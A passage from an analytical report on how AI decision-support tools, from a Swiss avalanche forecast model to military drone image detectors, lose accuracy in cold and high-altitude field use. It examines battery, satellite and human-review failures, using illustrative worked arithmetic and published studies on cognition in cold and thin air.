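Swiss avalanche forecasting shows how a learned system's scores on past data compare with its scores in use. Forecasters at the SLF, the Swiss snow research institute, publish an avalanche danger level from 1 to 5 for each region. SLF researchers trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on more than 20 years of weather measurements and physics-based simulations of the snow cover. On past winters, a version trained on the published levels chose the right level 74–76% of the time, and a version trained on quality-checked levels did so 72–78% of the time.

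The researchers then ran the model live in the winter of 2020–21. *Assessing the performance and explainability of an avalanche danger forecast model* (Pérez-Guillén, Techel and colleagues, 2025) reports about 70% agreement with the published danger levels for dry-snow avalanches, with equally good results from measured and forecast weather. Forecasters began using the model in their discussions only in the winter of 2023–24, after a three-year test phase, according to Snow Industry News' *SLF, Swiss Institute for Snow & Avalanche Research Develops AI*. Such a phase is close to shadow mode, in which a system runs on live data and testers record its output without letting anyone act on it.

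A drop of about five points is small compared with Maven's. The model was tested in the same mountains where it was trained, with the same kinds of measurements, and its training data covered about 20 winters, so the shift was mild in Miller's terms. But the test covered only one winter, and a winter with an unusual snowpack could have given a different figure.

The harder problem is that the 70% measures agreement with the published danger level, which is itself a human forecast. No instrument can measure the true level. Forecaster Frank Techel told Snow Industry News that the model is sometimes clearly wrong, "but we are also wrong sometimes". Swissinfo's *Avalanche forecasters train AI to help predict risks* reports the researchers' view that 75% accuracy matches the reliability of an experienced human forecaster.

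If the forecasters' published level is correct 75% of the time, a perfect model would agree with it only 75% of the time and would seem to be wrong on a quarter of days. A model that agrees 70% of the time could have a true accuracy anywhere from 45%, if it repeats every human error and adds its own, to 95%, if it is right whenever the forecasters are wrong. A model trained on the forecasters' past levels could easily learn their habits, including their mistakes.

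In *Evaluating the predictive performance of human avalanche forecasts and model predictions*, Techel and colleagues later compared both kinds of forecast with avalanche data from the three winters from 2022–23 to 2024–25. They took places where an avalanche had released and places where none had, and checked how steeply the share of avalanches rose with the forecast danger. It rose steeply for both the model and human forecasts, with a small but statistically significant advantage for the human ones. By then the human forecasts already drew on the models' output, so the two were not independent.

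Observed avalanches are better ground truth than a colleague's opinion, but the observations are incomplete. If nobody skis a slope because of the forecast danger, we can't tell whether a skier would have triggered an avalanche there. Few people are out during a storm to see avalanches.

### Gaps for cold and altitude

The three cases support using a benchmark to choose between similar learned systems. They support trusting its percentages only where the new conditions resemble the benchmark's, as in Switzerland. The evidence is most limited for deep cold and high mountains.

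Zhang and colleagues had about a fifth as many cold records as heat records, and many of the cold records came from neighbouring cells in the same cold spell. Wessel and colleagues tested only heat, so the learned ensembles' lead may not hold at −40 °C. Physics World reports that Zhang and Engelke's team is now testing probabilistic models in the same way as the single-answer ones, which may fill this gap.

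True temperatures in mountains are uncertain because the two datasets used to score forecasts differ considerably there. Overall, ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the starting data for ECMWF's own forecasts contain 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. When Wessel and colleagues scored the learned ensembles against ERA5 instead of ECMWF's data, most of the ensembles' advantage in mountainous areas disappeared. The learned models did better again when compared with readings from 5,778 weather stations, where 50–52% of records were above every member of the learned ensembles and 62–63% were above every member of the physics ensemble. Forecasts for a high valley without a station can't be checked this way.

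The missing evidence for image detectors is a graph like Miller's with accuracy on real snow images on one axis. Maven's developers may have had the material for one. *Point, click, destroy* recounts that in 2021–22 they cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine, but it doesn't explain how they chose. If they scored even 50 of the 1,500 on both desert and snow images, those scores would show whether the best detector in the desert is also the best in snow, and how much accuracy a buyer should expect to lose.

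## What fails in the field: the model or everything around it

A benchmark score measures how well a model processes the images it receives. During JPMRC 26-02, an exercise held in Alaska in February 2026, the brigade's drones often had no images to send, and at one point the commander lost contact with most of his staff. If failures like these are the main limit on decision support in the cold, a better detector would help little, and testers should put more of their effort into batteries and radios.

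### Grounded drones and a divided headquarters

Moerbe describes a chain reaction in which cold damaged the brigade's equipment, and the damage then crippled communications and command. Small drones lacked the power to stay up for long, and wind or poor visibility sometimes grounded them. A drone with a top speed of 15 metres per second drifts backwards when it flies into a gust of 18 metres per second (40 mph). Observers wrote that most of the brigade's artillery fire was unobserved and not affecting the enemy, because the gunners were choosing targets based on the terrain. Whenever drones could fly, long-range fire was effective. That contrast is the best evidence in his account that a lack of images held the brigade back, though weather that suits drones also suits gunners and vehicles.

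The opposing force got more out of its drones in the same weather, finding the brigade partly by spotting ski trails in the snow. It began in fixed defensive positions, where crews could swap or charge batteries between flights. Units on the move couldn't recharge as easily. This is close to a natural experiment on the value of a power supply, but Moerbe gives no count of flights and doesn't compare the two sides' aircraft.

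Larger drones stayed in the air longer and located enemy radio emissions for the artillery. A technician told Breaking Defense that one model, the Vector AI, could fly for up to three hours at −20 to −30 °F, while many other drones lasted ten minutes at full throttle. But soldiers had not yet found a small drone that could fly consistently in more than light rain or dry snow.

The brigade headquarters put most of its staff in a "sanctuary" in the rear and a small group with the commander near the front, so that the forward post would be harder to find. When the link between them failed, the commander was cut off from about two thirds of his staff. Elsewhere, batteries and satellite links failed, and command posts lost communications. One observer thought units were spending too much effort on their artillery software and too little on restoring communications.

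The cracked tablets are less well documented. The brigade commander said that tablets crack near −40 degrees, but this was a general remark about the Arctic, not a logged failure from this exercise. The wind chills in Moerbe's daily record don't show how cold the tablets became, because wind cools a tablet faster but can't take it below air temperature.

Moerbe adds that units hadn't rehearsed manual alternatives to Maven and the brigade's other digital systems. His account is good evidence that the equipment around the software failed, but he does not measure any model's accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the software would have given the right answers with working equipment.

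The observers' logs probably also understate the model's share of the failures. Observers can easily see and record a dead battery or a howitzer with a blown strut. Without ground truth to check detections against, wrong ones could have been common in Alaska and never appeared in the logs.

Men Against Machines, a Canadian trial, tested the models directly. Scientists measured how well commercially available AI systems could identify camouflaged troops and vehicles from drones (Government of Canada, 2026). The soldiers knew that they were there to fool the software, so the scientists had a way to know what it had missed. The trial took place in Quebec in early September, so it did not test the batteries in extreme cold.

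Simple equipment caused trouble in Alaska too. Eye on the Arctic's *Cold reality* (2026) draws on internal evaluations of the Canadian battalion that served with the brigade. One evaluator watched soldiers struggle with a camping stove and a ten-man tent. Defence experts concluded that troops should rely less on technology. The battalion's commander disputed the criticism of his soldiers' skills and said they had trained for winter for a year.

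### Cold batteries and iced propellers

A lithium-ion cell delivers current because lithium ions leave one electrode, cross a liquid electrolyte and enter the other. *Challenges and Prospects of Low‐Temperature Rechargeable Batteries* explains that cold slows every step. The electrolyte thickens, the ions shed the solvent molecules around them less readily, and they diffuse more slowly through the electrodes. If it is cold enough, the solvent freezes. *Low-Temperature Electrolytes for Lithium-Ion Batteries* adds that metallic lithium plates faster inside a cold cell, which makes the battery less safe.

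Slower ions mean a higher internal resistance. If V₀ is the cell's voltage at rest, I the current and R the internal resistance, then the device receives

V = V₀ − I · R

*A Stochastic Hybrid Automaton for Smartphone Battery Dynamics* (2026) models the effect of temperature on R as

R(T) = R_ref · exp[(E / R_g) · (1/T − 1/T_ref)]

where T is the absolute temperature, R_ref the resistance at a reference temperature T_ref, R_g the gas constant and E an energy that depends on the cell's chemistry. With E at 20 kilojoules per mole (an invented value), cooling a cell from 25 °C to −20 °C multiplies its resistance by 4.2.

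A drone that shuts down below 3.0 volts might run on a cell that rests at 3.7 volts, with a resistance of 0.01 ohms when warm and 0.042 ohms when cold. During a full-throttle climb that draws 20 amps, the warm cell supplies 3.5 volts but the cold one supplies only 2.86, so the drone shuts down with charge left in the battery. At 10 amps the cold cell still supplies 3.28 volts, and the drone keeps flying. Cold is therefore most likely to cause a shutdown during short bursts of heavy use.

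Cold can also make the battery gauge misleading. In *Electric Racing Kart with BLDC Drive, LiFePO4 Battery System, Traction Control* (2026), a racing kart's low-voltage alarm went off whenever the driver accelerated on cold cells, although they held plenty of charge, and stopped once the cells had warmed up. The builders logged no temperatures or currents, so this is only an anecdote, but the cause applies to any alarm that relies on voltage alone. Software that estimates a drone's remaining flight time from voltage alone would recall the drone too early in the cold.

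Cold also reduces the total energy a battery can deliver. *Jointly Managing Electrical and Thermal Energy in Solar- and Battery-powered Computer Systems* (2023) measured about 80% of the usual capacity at 0 °C and 50% near −20 °C. *A Balloon-Borne Very Long Baseline Interferometry Experiment in the Stratosphere* (2018) found about 75% and 50% at the same temperatures.

Colonel Joshua Glonek, who commanded a US brigade in Germany in the winter of 2025, told Defense One that freezing temperatures would cut drone flight times in half (*Chilling effects*, 2025). He didn't give the temperature. By the figures above, lost battery capacity explains the whole drop only if it was near −20 °C. Otherwise, ice probably contributed, since the brigade flew in freezing rain and sleet and its propellers iced over.

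Ice forms on propeller blades when droplets that are still liquid below 0 °C hit them and freeze. The ice changes the blades' shape, so the motors need more power for the same lift, and an uneven coat shakes the camera. Very cold air contains few liquid droplets, so a propeller can ice up faster on a German winter day just below freezing than on an Alaskan day at −30 °C. A tester who picks the coldest day will therefore miss the worst icing.

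*Bitter cold complicates Ukraine's drone defence* (Wojazer and Vermaak, 2026) describes an interceptor drone in Ukraine whose camera froze mid-mission at −20 °C. It also reports that winter helps drones find people, because tracks show in snow and warm bodies stand out against cold ground. The same weather may therefore make people easier for a detector to find but make the camera supplying its images more likely to fail.

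Heat solves much of the battery problem. The Alaska brigade had good results with chargers that contain heating packs, though it needed more of them. The telescope's builders put their batteries and electronics in a box that stayed at about 10 °C in a chamber simulating the stratosphere. Heat from a processor can also warm a battery, so a drone that runs its detector on board recovers some of the energy its computer uses. However, a small drone can carry only limited insulation, and its small battery cools faster than a large one because it has more surface for its volume.

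### Satellites near the horizon

In the Arctic, satellite coverage is less reliable and GPS signals are weaker or less accurate, according to Defence Stories' *Operating drones in the Arctic* (2026), a Canadian defence publication. Geometry explains part of this. Many communications satellites stay above the equator, so they appear lower in the sky the farther north a user goes. At latitude φ, the highest angle e at which such a satellite can stand above the horizon follows from

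tan e = (cos φ − 0.151) / sin φ

where 0.151 is the Earth's radius divided by the radius of the orbit. The Alaska training area lies at about 65° north, which gives an angle of 17°. A ridge 300 metres higher than a terminal will block the signal if it stands within about a kilometre in the satellite's direction. Beyond 81° north the satellite is below the horizon.

One observer at JPMRC 26-02 warned that any disruption to MUOS, a US military satellite system, would be crippling. Its satellites stay close to the equator, so they appear low in the sky from high latitudes. Another observer linked a unit's struggle with command and control to the terrain. Ridges may have blocked the satellite links, but Moerbe doesn't say why the links failed. Low-orbit networks such as Starshield avoid the low angle, but their satellites cross the sky in minutes, so a terminal needs a wide, clear view to follow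 them.

The upper atmosphere adds a separate difficulty. Charged particles from the Sun follow the Earth's magnetic field towards the polar regions, where they cause the aurora and leave uneven patches of free electrons. A GPS signal that crosses a patch arrives late, which adds an apparent distance of

40.3 · N / f² metres

where N is the number of electrons in a column one metre square along the signal's path and f is the frequency in hertz. At the main civilian GPS frequency, an extra 10¹⁷ electrons adds 1.6 metres, which would hardly matter to an officer choosing between valleys. The greater risk is that the patches make the signal flicker so fast that the receiver loses it and has no new position to send.

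An enemy can deliberately cause the same effect with a jammer. GPS signals are so faint at ground level that a weak transmitter nearby can drown them out, and a jammer can also cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot. In Ukraine, crews now control some drones through a long fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't affect. The Alaska division has practised countering enemy drones in extreme cold and a contested radio spectrum, according to the U.S. Army's *11th Airborne Division Conducts Groundbreaking UAS Experimentation in Alaska*. Such practice matters because a headquarters that stops receiving positions can't tell from the loss alone whether the cause is enemy jamming, the aurora or a flat battery.

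### Thin air at 4,500 metres

At 4,500 metres, air is about 63% as dense as at sea level. A rotor's lift is proportional to air density and to the square of the rotor's speed, so a drone loses 37% of its lift at the same rotor speed. To hover, it has to spin its rotors about 26% faster (1/√0.63 = 1.26), and in the ideal case the power it needs also rises by 26%. A battery that lasts 30 minutes at sea level then lasts 24 minutes, or 12 if cold has halved its capacity. Cold air is slightly denser, which restores a few percent of the lift.

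Computers lose some of their cooling at 4,500 metres. A fan moves the same volume of air as at sea level, but that air has 63% of the mass, so it carries away less heat for each degree that it warms. If the fan's air removes all the heat, a processor that runs 40 °C above the surrounding air at sea level would run about 63 °C above it at this altitude. That is harmless on a winter day at −20 °C, but on a summer afternoon at 25 °C the processor reaches 88 °C. Many processors slow down automatically at that temperature to avoid damage, and detections then arrive late. India's July exercise in Sikkim was therefore more likely to expose a cooling fault than a winter one would have been.

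### How an outage turns into bad advice

A cracked tablet is a visible outage, because the officer knows he has no advice and can send a scout. A silent failure gives him no such warning. The same fault can be visible to one person and silent to another. For example, a drone pilot knows his battery died after ten minutes, but a planner 20 kilometres away sees only a map with no enemy on it.

The planner may conclude that the valley is empty, when in fact nothing flew over it. Suppose that there was a 30% chance of an enemy vehicle in the valley and that a completed flight finds 70% of vehicles (invented figures). If the drone flew and found nothing, the chance that a vehicle is there falls to

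(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7) = 11%

If the drone never took off, the chance is still 30%. A map that looks the same whether or not the drone flew leads the planner to underestimate the danger by a factor of almost three, even if the detector performs as well as it did on its benchmark. Software can avoid this by marking unsearched ground and showing when a sensor last covered each area.

The risk is greater where sensors are sparse and an empty area on a map may mean only that nobody was monitoring it. The Government of Canada's *Evaluation of Arctic Operations* counts only 46 active warning-radar sites across the country's North, which makes up 40% of its land, and notes that the Earth's curvature limits radar satellites there.

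Old positions can also mislead. A snowmobile that travels at 30 km/h can be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its last reported position after 20 minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometres. If the screen still shows it as a single point, a tool that warns gunners about friendly troops can clear fire onto the place where the snowmobile is now and forbid fire where it no longer is. Splitting a headquarters adds to the danger, because if the link between the two halves fails, each can go on working from its own map and the maps stop matching. Moerbe doesn't report that this happened in Alaska or connect old positions with the suspected friendly-fire incident.

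Missing images also distort rankings. If flights over a stormy valley fall by half, detections there fall by about half, even though the enemy hasn't moved. A program that ranks valleys by recent detections will send the next drone elsewhere, and detections in the stormy valley will fall further. The brigade's gunners couldn't correct such an error afterwards because, according to observers, no mission had produced a damage assessment.

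Cold can make the model itself wrong even when every sensor and link works. The brigade used more fuel than forecast because soldiers ran heaters to keep vehicles from freezing. *Arctic Warfighting* (Grimm and LaFleur, 2025) reports that a year earlier, when temperatures fell to −37 °F, vehicles ran continuously because a stopped vehicle's battery could die. Moerbe doesn't say whether people or software made the fuel forecast, but a model trained on data from vehicles whose engines were off at night would also have underestimated fuel use.

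### The arithmetic of a chain

An invented example helps to show when a better model is worth buying. A staff makes 1,000 requests for a drone search during an exercise. The weather allows a flight 50% of the time, the battery lasts for 80% of flights, the link works for 70%, the tablet works for 90%, and the model is right in 90% of the cases that reach it. If the parts fail independently, the chance of a useful answer is

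0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 23%

The table shows what happens to the requests at each step in the chain, and compares a model that is right 99% of the time with a link that works 95% of the time.

| Requests remaining after | As it stands | Better model | Better link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Battery | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Link | 280 | 280 | 380 |
| Tablet | 252 | 252 | 342 |
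| Model (useful answers) | 227 | 249 | 308 |

The better model makes a tenth as many errors as the old one but raises the share of useful answers only to 25%. The better radio link raises it to 31%, so on these figures the money should go to the radio.

That conclusion depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Model failures give the staff wrong answers, while bad weather or a dead battery leaves them with none. The current chain produces 25 wrong answers. The better model would reduce that to about three, while the better link would raise it to 34 because more answers get through. If a wrong answer does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a right one does good, the better model is the better purchase. This assumes that the staff can tell when an answer is missing. If they take a missing answer to mean that the valley is empty, the weather and the link also produce wrong answers,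 and far more of them than the model does.

The result also depends on the model being right 90% of the time. If it is right only 30% of the time, the 2024 figure for Maven in snow, the chain yields 76 useful answers. The better link would raise that to 103, while raising the model's accuracy to 90% would raise it to 227. Outsiders can't tell which case applied to the brigade in Alaska.

Multiplying the averages is also misleading when one cold spell affects every part. Keep the same five averages, but let half the days be mild and half severe:

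| | Weather | Battery | Link | Tablet | Model | Useful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild days | 90% | 98% | 95% | 98% | 97% | 80% |
| Severe days | 10% | 62% | 45% | 82% | 83% | 2% |

Over all days, 41% of answers are useful, nearly twice the figure from the multiplication, but on severe days the staff gets almost no useful answers. The better link also helps less. If it works 98% of the time on mild days and 92% on severe ones, its average is again 95%, but useful answers rise by only two percentage points instead of eight, because the old link mostly failed on days when the drones couldn't fly anyway.

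Weather can also push the result in the opposite direction. Clear winter nights let the ground lose heat, so good flying weather often comes with cold that weakens batteries. Suppose half of requests come on clear days, when drones can fly 90% of the time and 65% of batteries last, and half on cloudy days, when the figures are 10% and 95%. Then 34% of requests have both flyable weather and a battery that lasts, but multiplying the averages would give 40%. A tester therefore needs to record all five parts on the same day, because separate averages don't show which failures happen together.

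### Arctic Edge and Cold Response

The equipment held up better at Arctic Edge 2026, an American-led exercise in Alaska and Greenland. CBS News' *Military exercises in Alaska and Greenland test forces* describes a test at Fort Greely, Alaska, in which the defenders had to detect a single drone and a swarm of about six. Lieutenant General Robert Davis, head of Alaska Command, said that at least one sensor detected every drone and that the cold hadn't harmed the counter-drone systems. He said the systems are mostly electronic and don't necessarily need batteries.

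Fort Greely also had several types of sensor covering the same sky, so one failure didn't stop the whole system. If three sensors each detect 60% of drones and miss them independently, together they detect 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%. A fixed base can run several sensors, but a patrol with one drone and one tablet can't. The Fort Greely result supports the view that power and spare equipment matter a great deal in the cold.

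The test is weaker evidence that the site would detect nearly every drone. If each scenario ran once, there were about seven drones, and detecting all seven rules out only miss rates above about 35% at 95% confidence. Even that limit is optimistic, because the drones in the swarm flew together. Davis gave no count of false alarms and no temperature for the test, though CBS News notes that the area can reach −40 °F. Aircraft elsewhere in the exercise had problems because crews new to the Arctic cracked windows by opening them too soon or failed to warm hydraulic systems.

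Small drones had more mixed results at Cold Response 2026, a NATO exercise in northern Norway from 9 to 19 March. Almost every Norwegian Army unit flew the Skydio X10D, an American reconnaissance drone. An officer who flies it told Military Times that it had performed relatively well but that battery life was a key difficulty. An American marine who runs a drone centre also said power was among the biggest problems. Neither gave a flight time or a temperature, so their accounts can't be compared with the ten minutes in Alaska. Both were judging whether the drone could fly and send back pictures, not whether software had identified the right objects in them.

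## Can cold, tired or oxygen-starved users catch the system's errors?

In 2024 John Cogbill, then deputy commander of the 18th Airborne Corps, said that a person could always override its algorithms. According to Breaking Defense, he now commands the 11th Airborne Division in Alaska, where his soldiers might have to override algorithms at −30 or −40 degrees. Armies usually rely on this safeguard, but it works only if the person notices that the advice is wrong. Cold, thin air and lack of sleep may make people less likely to notice errors when snow is also causing the software to make more of them.

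### What a reviewer adds

Suppose that software answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a picture shows a vehicle, and an officer accepts or reverses each answer. If the software is right in a fraction a of cases, and the officer reverses a fraction c of its wrong answers and a fraction w of its right ones, then the accuracy after review is

a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

Review helps only if the officer corrects more errors than he introduces. This means (1 − a)c must be larger than a · w, where a is the software's accuracy, c is the share of its wrong answers that he reverses, and w is the share of its right answers that he reverses. When the software is right 90% of the time, it gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so he has to reverse wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which he reverses right ones.

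Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, lowers both c and w. The table compares three invented officers: an alert one (c = 60%, w = 5%), a cold and tired one who makes more mistakes of both kinds (c = 40%, w = 8%), and one with a strong automation bias (c = 20%, w = 1%).

| Software alone | Alert officer | Cold, tired officer | Officer with automation bias |
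|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.5% | 86.8% | 91.1% |
| 60% | 81.0% | 71.2% | 67.4% |

With the better software, the biased officer does about as well as the alert one, so an observer in clear weather would see nothing to correct. When snow cuts the software's accuracy to 60%, he falls almost 14 points behind the alert officer. He reasonably trusted the software after seeing it succeed on clear days, and when it fails silently, he has no sign that it has become less reliable. The tired officer's results are worse than those of good software alone, but much better than those of bad software alone.

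Even in comfortable conditions, people using a model are often more or less accurate than the model alone. *ChatBench* (2025) compares the accuracy of two language models on benchmark questions with that of people answering with the models' help. For GPT-4o, the stronger model, people with help were less accurate than the model alone on 57% of questions and more accurate on 15%. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, they were less accurate on 39% and more accurate on 44%. Both models are now about two years old, so the exact shares are out of date, but the pattern makes sense. A stronger model gets more questions right, so its users have fewer errors to correct and more chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

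Some people answered a question alone, then again with a chatbot's help. With help, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right ones to wrong ones. At those rates, someone who is right 60% of the time alone would be right 0.9 × 60% + 0.54 × 40% = 76% of the time with help. If both rates held for people of every ability, anyone who was right more than 84% of the time alone would do worse with help. The rates probably vary with ability, though, and some people may have dropped a right answer for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. A chatbot's user also has to put the question into words, which an officer looking at a marked picture doesn't. Still, a benchmark score for the model would have been a poor guide to how well its users did.

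### Cold

Falla, Micarelli and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Cold Exposure on Cognitive Performance in Healthy Adults*, reviewed 18 experiments, ten in cold water and eight in cold air. Fifteen found some decline in mental performance. The air experiments show how small and how mixed the evidence is:

| Air temperature and time | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −10 °C, 30 minutes | 6 men | Slower at a test with conflicting colour words; memory and choice reactions unchanged |
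| −5 °C, two spells of 45 minutes | 13 men | Sustained attention fell; performance on two tasks at once did not |
| 2 °C, 3 hours | 6 men, 2 women | Watching for visual signals unchanged |
| 4 °C, 1 hour | 12 women | More false alarms, and quicker wrong answers |
| 5.5 °C, 90 minutes | 12 men | Clumsier hands; attention unchanged |
| 10 °C, 2 hours | 10 men | Attention and memory fell |
| 10 °C, 2 hours | 10 men | No change on the first day |

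The last two rows come from different teams that used nearly the same conditions and got different results, perhaps because they chose different tests.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain declines in 15 of 18 experiments. A study counts as a decline even if performance fell on only some of its tests. With seven independent tests (the number in the −10 °C experiment), a study would show at least one significant decline by chance about 16% of the time, or in about three of 18 studies. Journals may also prefer to publish declines, which would inflate the count. Falla and colleagues didn't combine the results into an average effect, so readers can't calculate from their review how many more software errors a cold officer would miss.

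No experiment used air colder than −10 °C, which is far milder than Alaska in February. But many of the volunteers sat in shorts and socks, and a well-dressed soldier at −30 °C may have warmer skin than they did. The volunteers' body temperatures are therefore a better guide than the air temperature. In the air experiments, the skin cooled while the core hardly changed, and six of the eight found a decline. Nine of the ten water experiments, in which the core often cooled by a degree or more, also found a decline.

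Researchers offer two explanations for these results. The distraction hypothesis is that discomfort takes attention away from the task, so people miss signals and answer slowly. The arousal hypothesis is that a slight drop in core temperature sharpens attention for a while before performance declines. Neither predicts the hasty wrong answers that the 12 women gave at 4 °C. An officer checking detections who misses a signal does not correct the software's error, and a false alarm may lead him to reject a correct answer.

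An officer who comes in from the cold to work at a screen may need some time before he is at his best. In the 10 °C experiment by Muller and colleagues, the men's scores stayed low while they warmed up at 25 °C, even after their body temperatures had returned to normal.

Experience of cold seems to help in some respects. Racinais and colleagues gave 22 elite skiers and 14 other men a planning puzzle at 8 °C. The other men became less accurate in the cold, but the skiers kept their accuracy and took longer over the hardest version. Training may have protected the skiers, or elite sport may select people who concentrate well in discomfort. When Jones and colleagues put 12 people in 10 °C water on seven consecutive days, working memory improved over the week (perhaps partly through practice at the test), while attention fell in every session. Reviewers need above all to stay attentive, so a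 week of acclimatisation may not protect them much.

### Low oxygen

There is more evidence on altitude. *A Meta‐Analysis of Multidimensional Cognitive Functions Changes* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) combined 739 results from 59 studies that compared people at 1,500 metres or higher with people at sea level. The average difference, measured as Hedges' g, was −0.424. Hedges' g is the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, about 66% of people at sea level do better than the typical person at altitude.

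| Ability | Results | g | Equivalent sea-level percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 43 | −0.923 | 18th |
| Long-term memory | 79 | −0.572 | 28th |
| Attention | 144 | −0.422 | 34th |
| Executive control | 161 | −0.403 | 34th |
| Psychomotor skill | 128 | −0.353 | 36th |
| Working memory | 166 | −0.322 | 37th |

Perception suffers most, and is probably the ability that matters most for checking an image detector. It includes comparing patterns and naming degraded pictures, tasks similar to judging whether a box in a snowy image contains a vehicle. In the first three days at altitude, the effect on perception was −0.43 between 2,500 and 4,000 metres and −1.12 above 4,000 metres, which is equivalent to the 13th percentile.

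Jiang and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies widely between tests and studies, with a standard deviation of about 1. If those effects follow a bell curve around the average of −0.424, about a third of them are zero or better, so the average is a poor guide to any one task. The results also show signs of publication bias, and the average shrinks to −0.34 without the 52 most extreme results.

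A commander could easily mistake 2,500 metres for a safety limit, because the paper reports a significant decline only above that altitude. The estimate for 1,500 to 2,500 metres is −0.386, almost as bad as the −0.439 for the next band, but it isn't significant because it is based on 32 results instead of 402. The decline was also significant in the first three days of a stay and after 30 days, but not in between. This is weak evidence that people acclimatise and then wear down. There are only 13 results for days three to seven, so the true effect in that period could be anywhere from −1.24 to +1.11, and the differences between lengths of stay were not significant.

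Other reviews disagree about which abilities fail first. *Mechanism, prevention and treatment of cognitive impairment caused by high altitude exposure* describes minimal effects at 2,000 to 3,000 metres, noticeable psychomotor decline at 3,000 to 4,000, poor spatial memory above 5,000 and particular trouble with short-term memory above 6,000. *Effects of Acute Hypoxic Exposure in Simulated Altitude in Healthy Adults* reports that reaction time, accuracy and memory got worse but attention did not change significantly. Jiang and colleagues found a clear drop in attention but excluded experiments in which people breathed low-oxygen gas at normal pressure, so the two reviews may cover different kinds of exposure.

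A simple count of results looks more reassuring. *Cognition and Neuropsychological Changes at Altitude* found a decline in only 74 of 173 test uses (43%). *Personality-Related Traits and Psychological and Cognitive Outcomes Under High-Altitude Hypoxia* found declines in 64.7% of laboratory results, while 66.4% of field results showed no change or an improvement. Both papers cover 112 different tests, and their figures match exactly if 33 of 51 laboratory results and 41 of 122 field results were declines. Acclimatisation may explain part of the difference between laboratory and field results, since people in the field have often had more time to adjust.

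But counting this way also makes small studies look reassuring when they may have missed a real decline. If altitude lowers scores by 0.42 standard deviations, a study comparing two groups of 20 will find a significant decline only about one time in four. A count of 43% is therefore compatible with a real decline on most tests.

Altitude may also make it harder to learn when to distrust a system. *Sleep loss effects on physiological and cognitive responses to systemic environmental hypoxia* cites a study in which climbers who ascended to 6,194 metres learned new skills more slowly than a comparison group, both during the climb and afterwards. A user who receives a retrained detector every 90 days has to keep learning where it goes wrong.

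### From laboratory tasks to a wrong detection

None of these experiments had volunteers check an AI system, so the claim that cold or thin air weakens human review is an inference. It is a reasonable one for errors that the reviewer must spot in a picture, because several of the tests measure similar skills.

The inference is weaker for automation bias. A person who is thinking slowly may accept advice to save effort, or may lose patience with it and switch it off, as the analysts in Somalia did with Maven's flickering marks. We can't tell from the experiments on cold and altitude which is more common, because the participants had no advice to accept or reject.

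The reviews also examine the stresses separately. Falla and colleagues excluded studies that mixed cold with exercise, workload, lack of oxygen or lack of sleep. Jiang and colleagues excluded studies that manipulated sleep, exercise or medication, along with mountaineers who had been to altitude repeatedly. This helps isolate a cause, but a winter patrol at 4,500 metres faces cold, lack of oxygen, hard work and broken sleep together. Adding the separate effects could overstate or understate the damage, depending on how they interact.

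If the inference is right, a tester can't estimate the safeguard's value by measuring the software in the field and the reviewer in a warm office. Suppose, for illustration, that the software is wrong in 5% of cases on mild days and 40% on severe days, and that the reviewer catches 80% of its errors on mild days and 50% on severe days. Uncaught errors then occur in 1% of cases on mild days and 20% on severe days, which averages 10.5% if the two kinds of day are equally common. Combining the software's average error rate of 22.5% with the reviewer's 80% catch rate in comfort would give only 4.5%. Using the reviewer's average catch rate of 65% would still give only 7.9%, because the reviewer misses a larger share of errors on the days when the software makes more of them.

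### Mittens, rest and manual skills in Alaska

During JPMRC 26-02, one soldier got frostbite from exposing a finger to use a device, so soldiers had good reason to keep their hands covered. The Army now offers styluses, but Breaking Defense notes that these are hard to use in thick mittens. The men in the 5.5 °C experiment also lost dexterity but stayed attentive, so a user may see that a detection is wrong and still struggle to reject it on the screen. If accepting a detection takes one tap and rejecting it takes a menu and a typed reason, mittens make users more likely to accept it even when they believe it is wrong.

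Troops also slept little. Moerbe reports that they got about four hours of rest in each halt of 10 to 12 hours and spent the remainder digging out snow, putting up tents, looking after equipment and changing or drying socks and underclothes. The figure comes from the Canadian battalion's mid-exercise review. It doesn't show how much troops slept per day, because Moerbe doesn't say how often the halts came, but leaders said that survival tasks cut into planning and rest and left soldiers exhausted.

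An observer described one unit as "too reliant on ATAK", a map application for phones and tablets. Without rehearsed manual procedures, a unit is in danger when batteries or links fail, and its users are also less able to catch the software's errors while everything works. An officer who can estimate fuel for a cold night by hand can compare his figure with the software's and look again if the two differ widely, instead of relying on a feeling that the forecast seems low.

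The Canadian army's internal evaluations of more than 400 members of the 3rd Battalion of the Royal Canadian Regiment, reported by Eye on the Arctic, raise doubts about more basic habits. According to one evaluation, a company "consistently demonstrated a lack of preparations needed to live in Arctic conditions". The evaluation also links the soldiers' trouble with stoves and tents to a scheme that let the regiment buy civilian equipment. Lieutenant-Colonel Aaron Corey, the commander who disputed the criticism, says every soldier on the exercise had to hold a cold-weather qualification.

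Pembroke Today reports army figures of about 30 soldiers who withdrew with frostbite and a few who went to hospital, though some participants thought the true number was higher. A participant quoted anonymously in Esprit de Corps' *Admitting Mistakes*, an opinion column, said the battalion had excellent cold-weather equipment, but some soldiers left it unused or used it wrongly because leaders cared more about travelling light and fast. An army spokesperson had earlier denied any sign that negligence or poor equipment caused above-normal injury rates. If the participant is right, soldiers in a hurry neglected equipment that protected them from injury, and users in a hurry might skip an optional check on a computer's advice even more readily.

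That comparison is only suggestive, because the published parts of the evaluations cover stoves, tents and winter skills and don't record whether any soldier accepted a wrong recommendation.

### What experienced people notice

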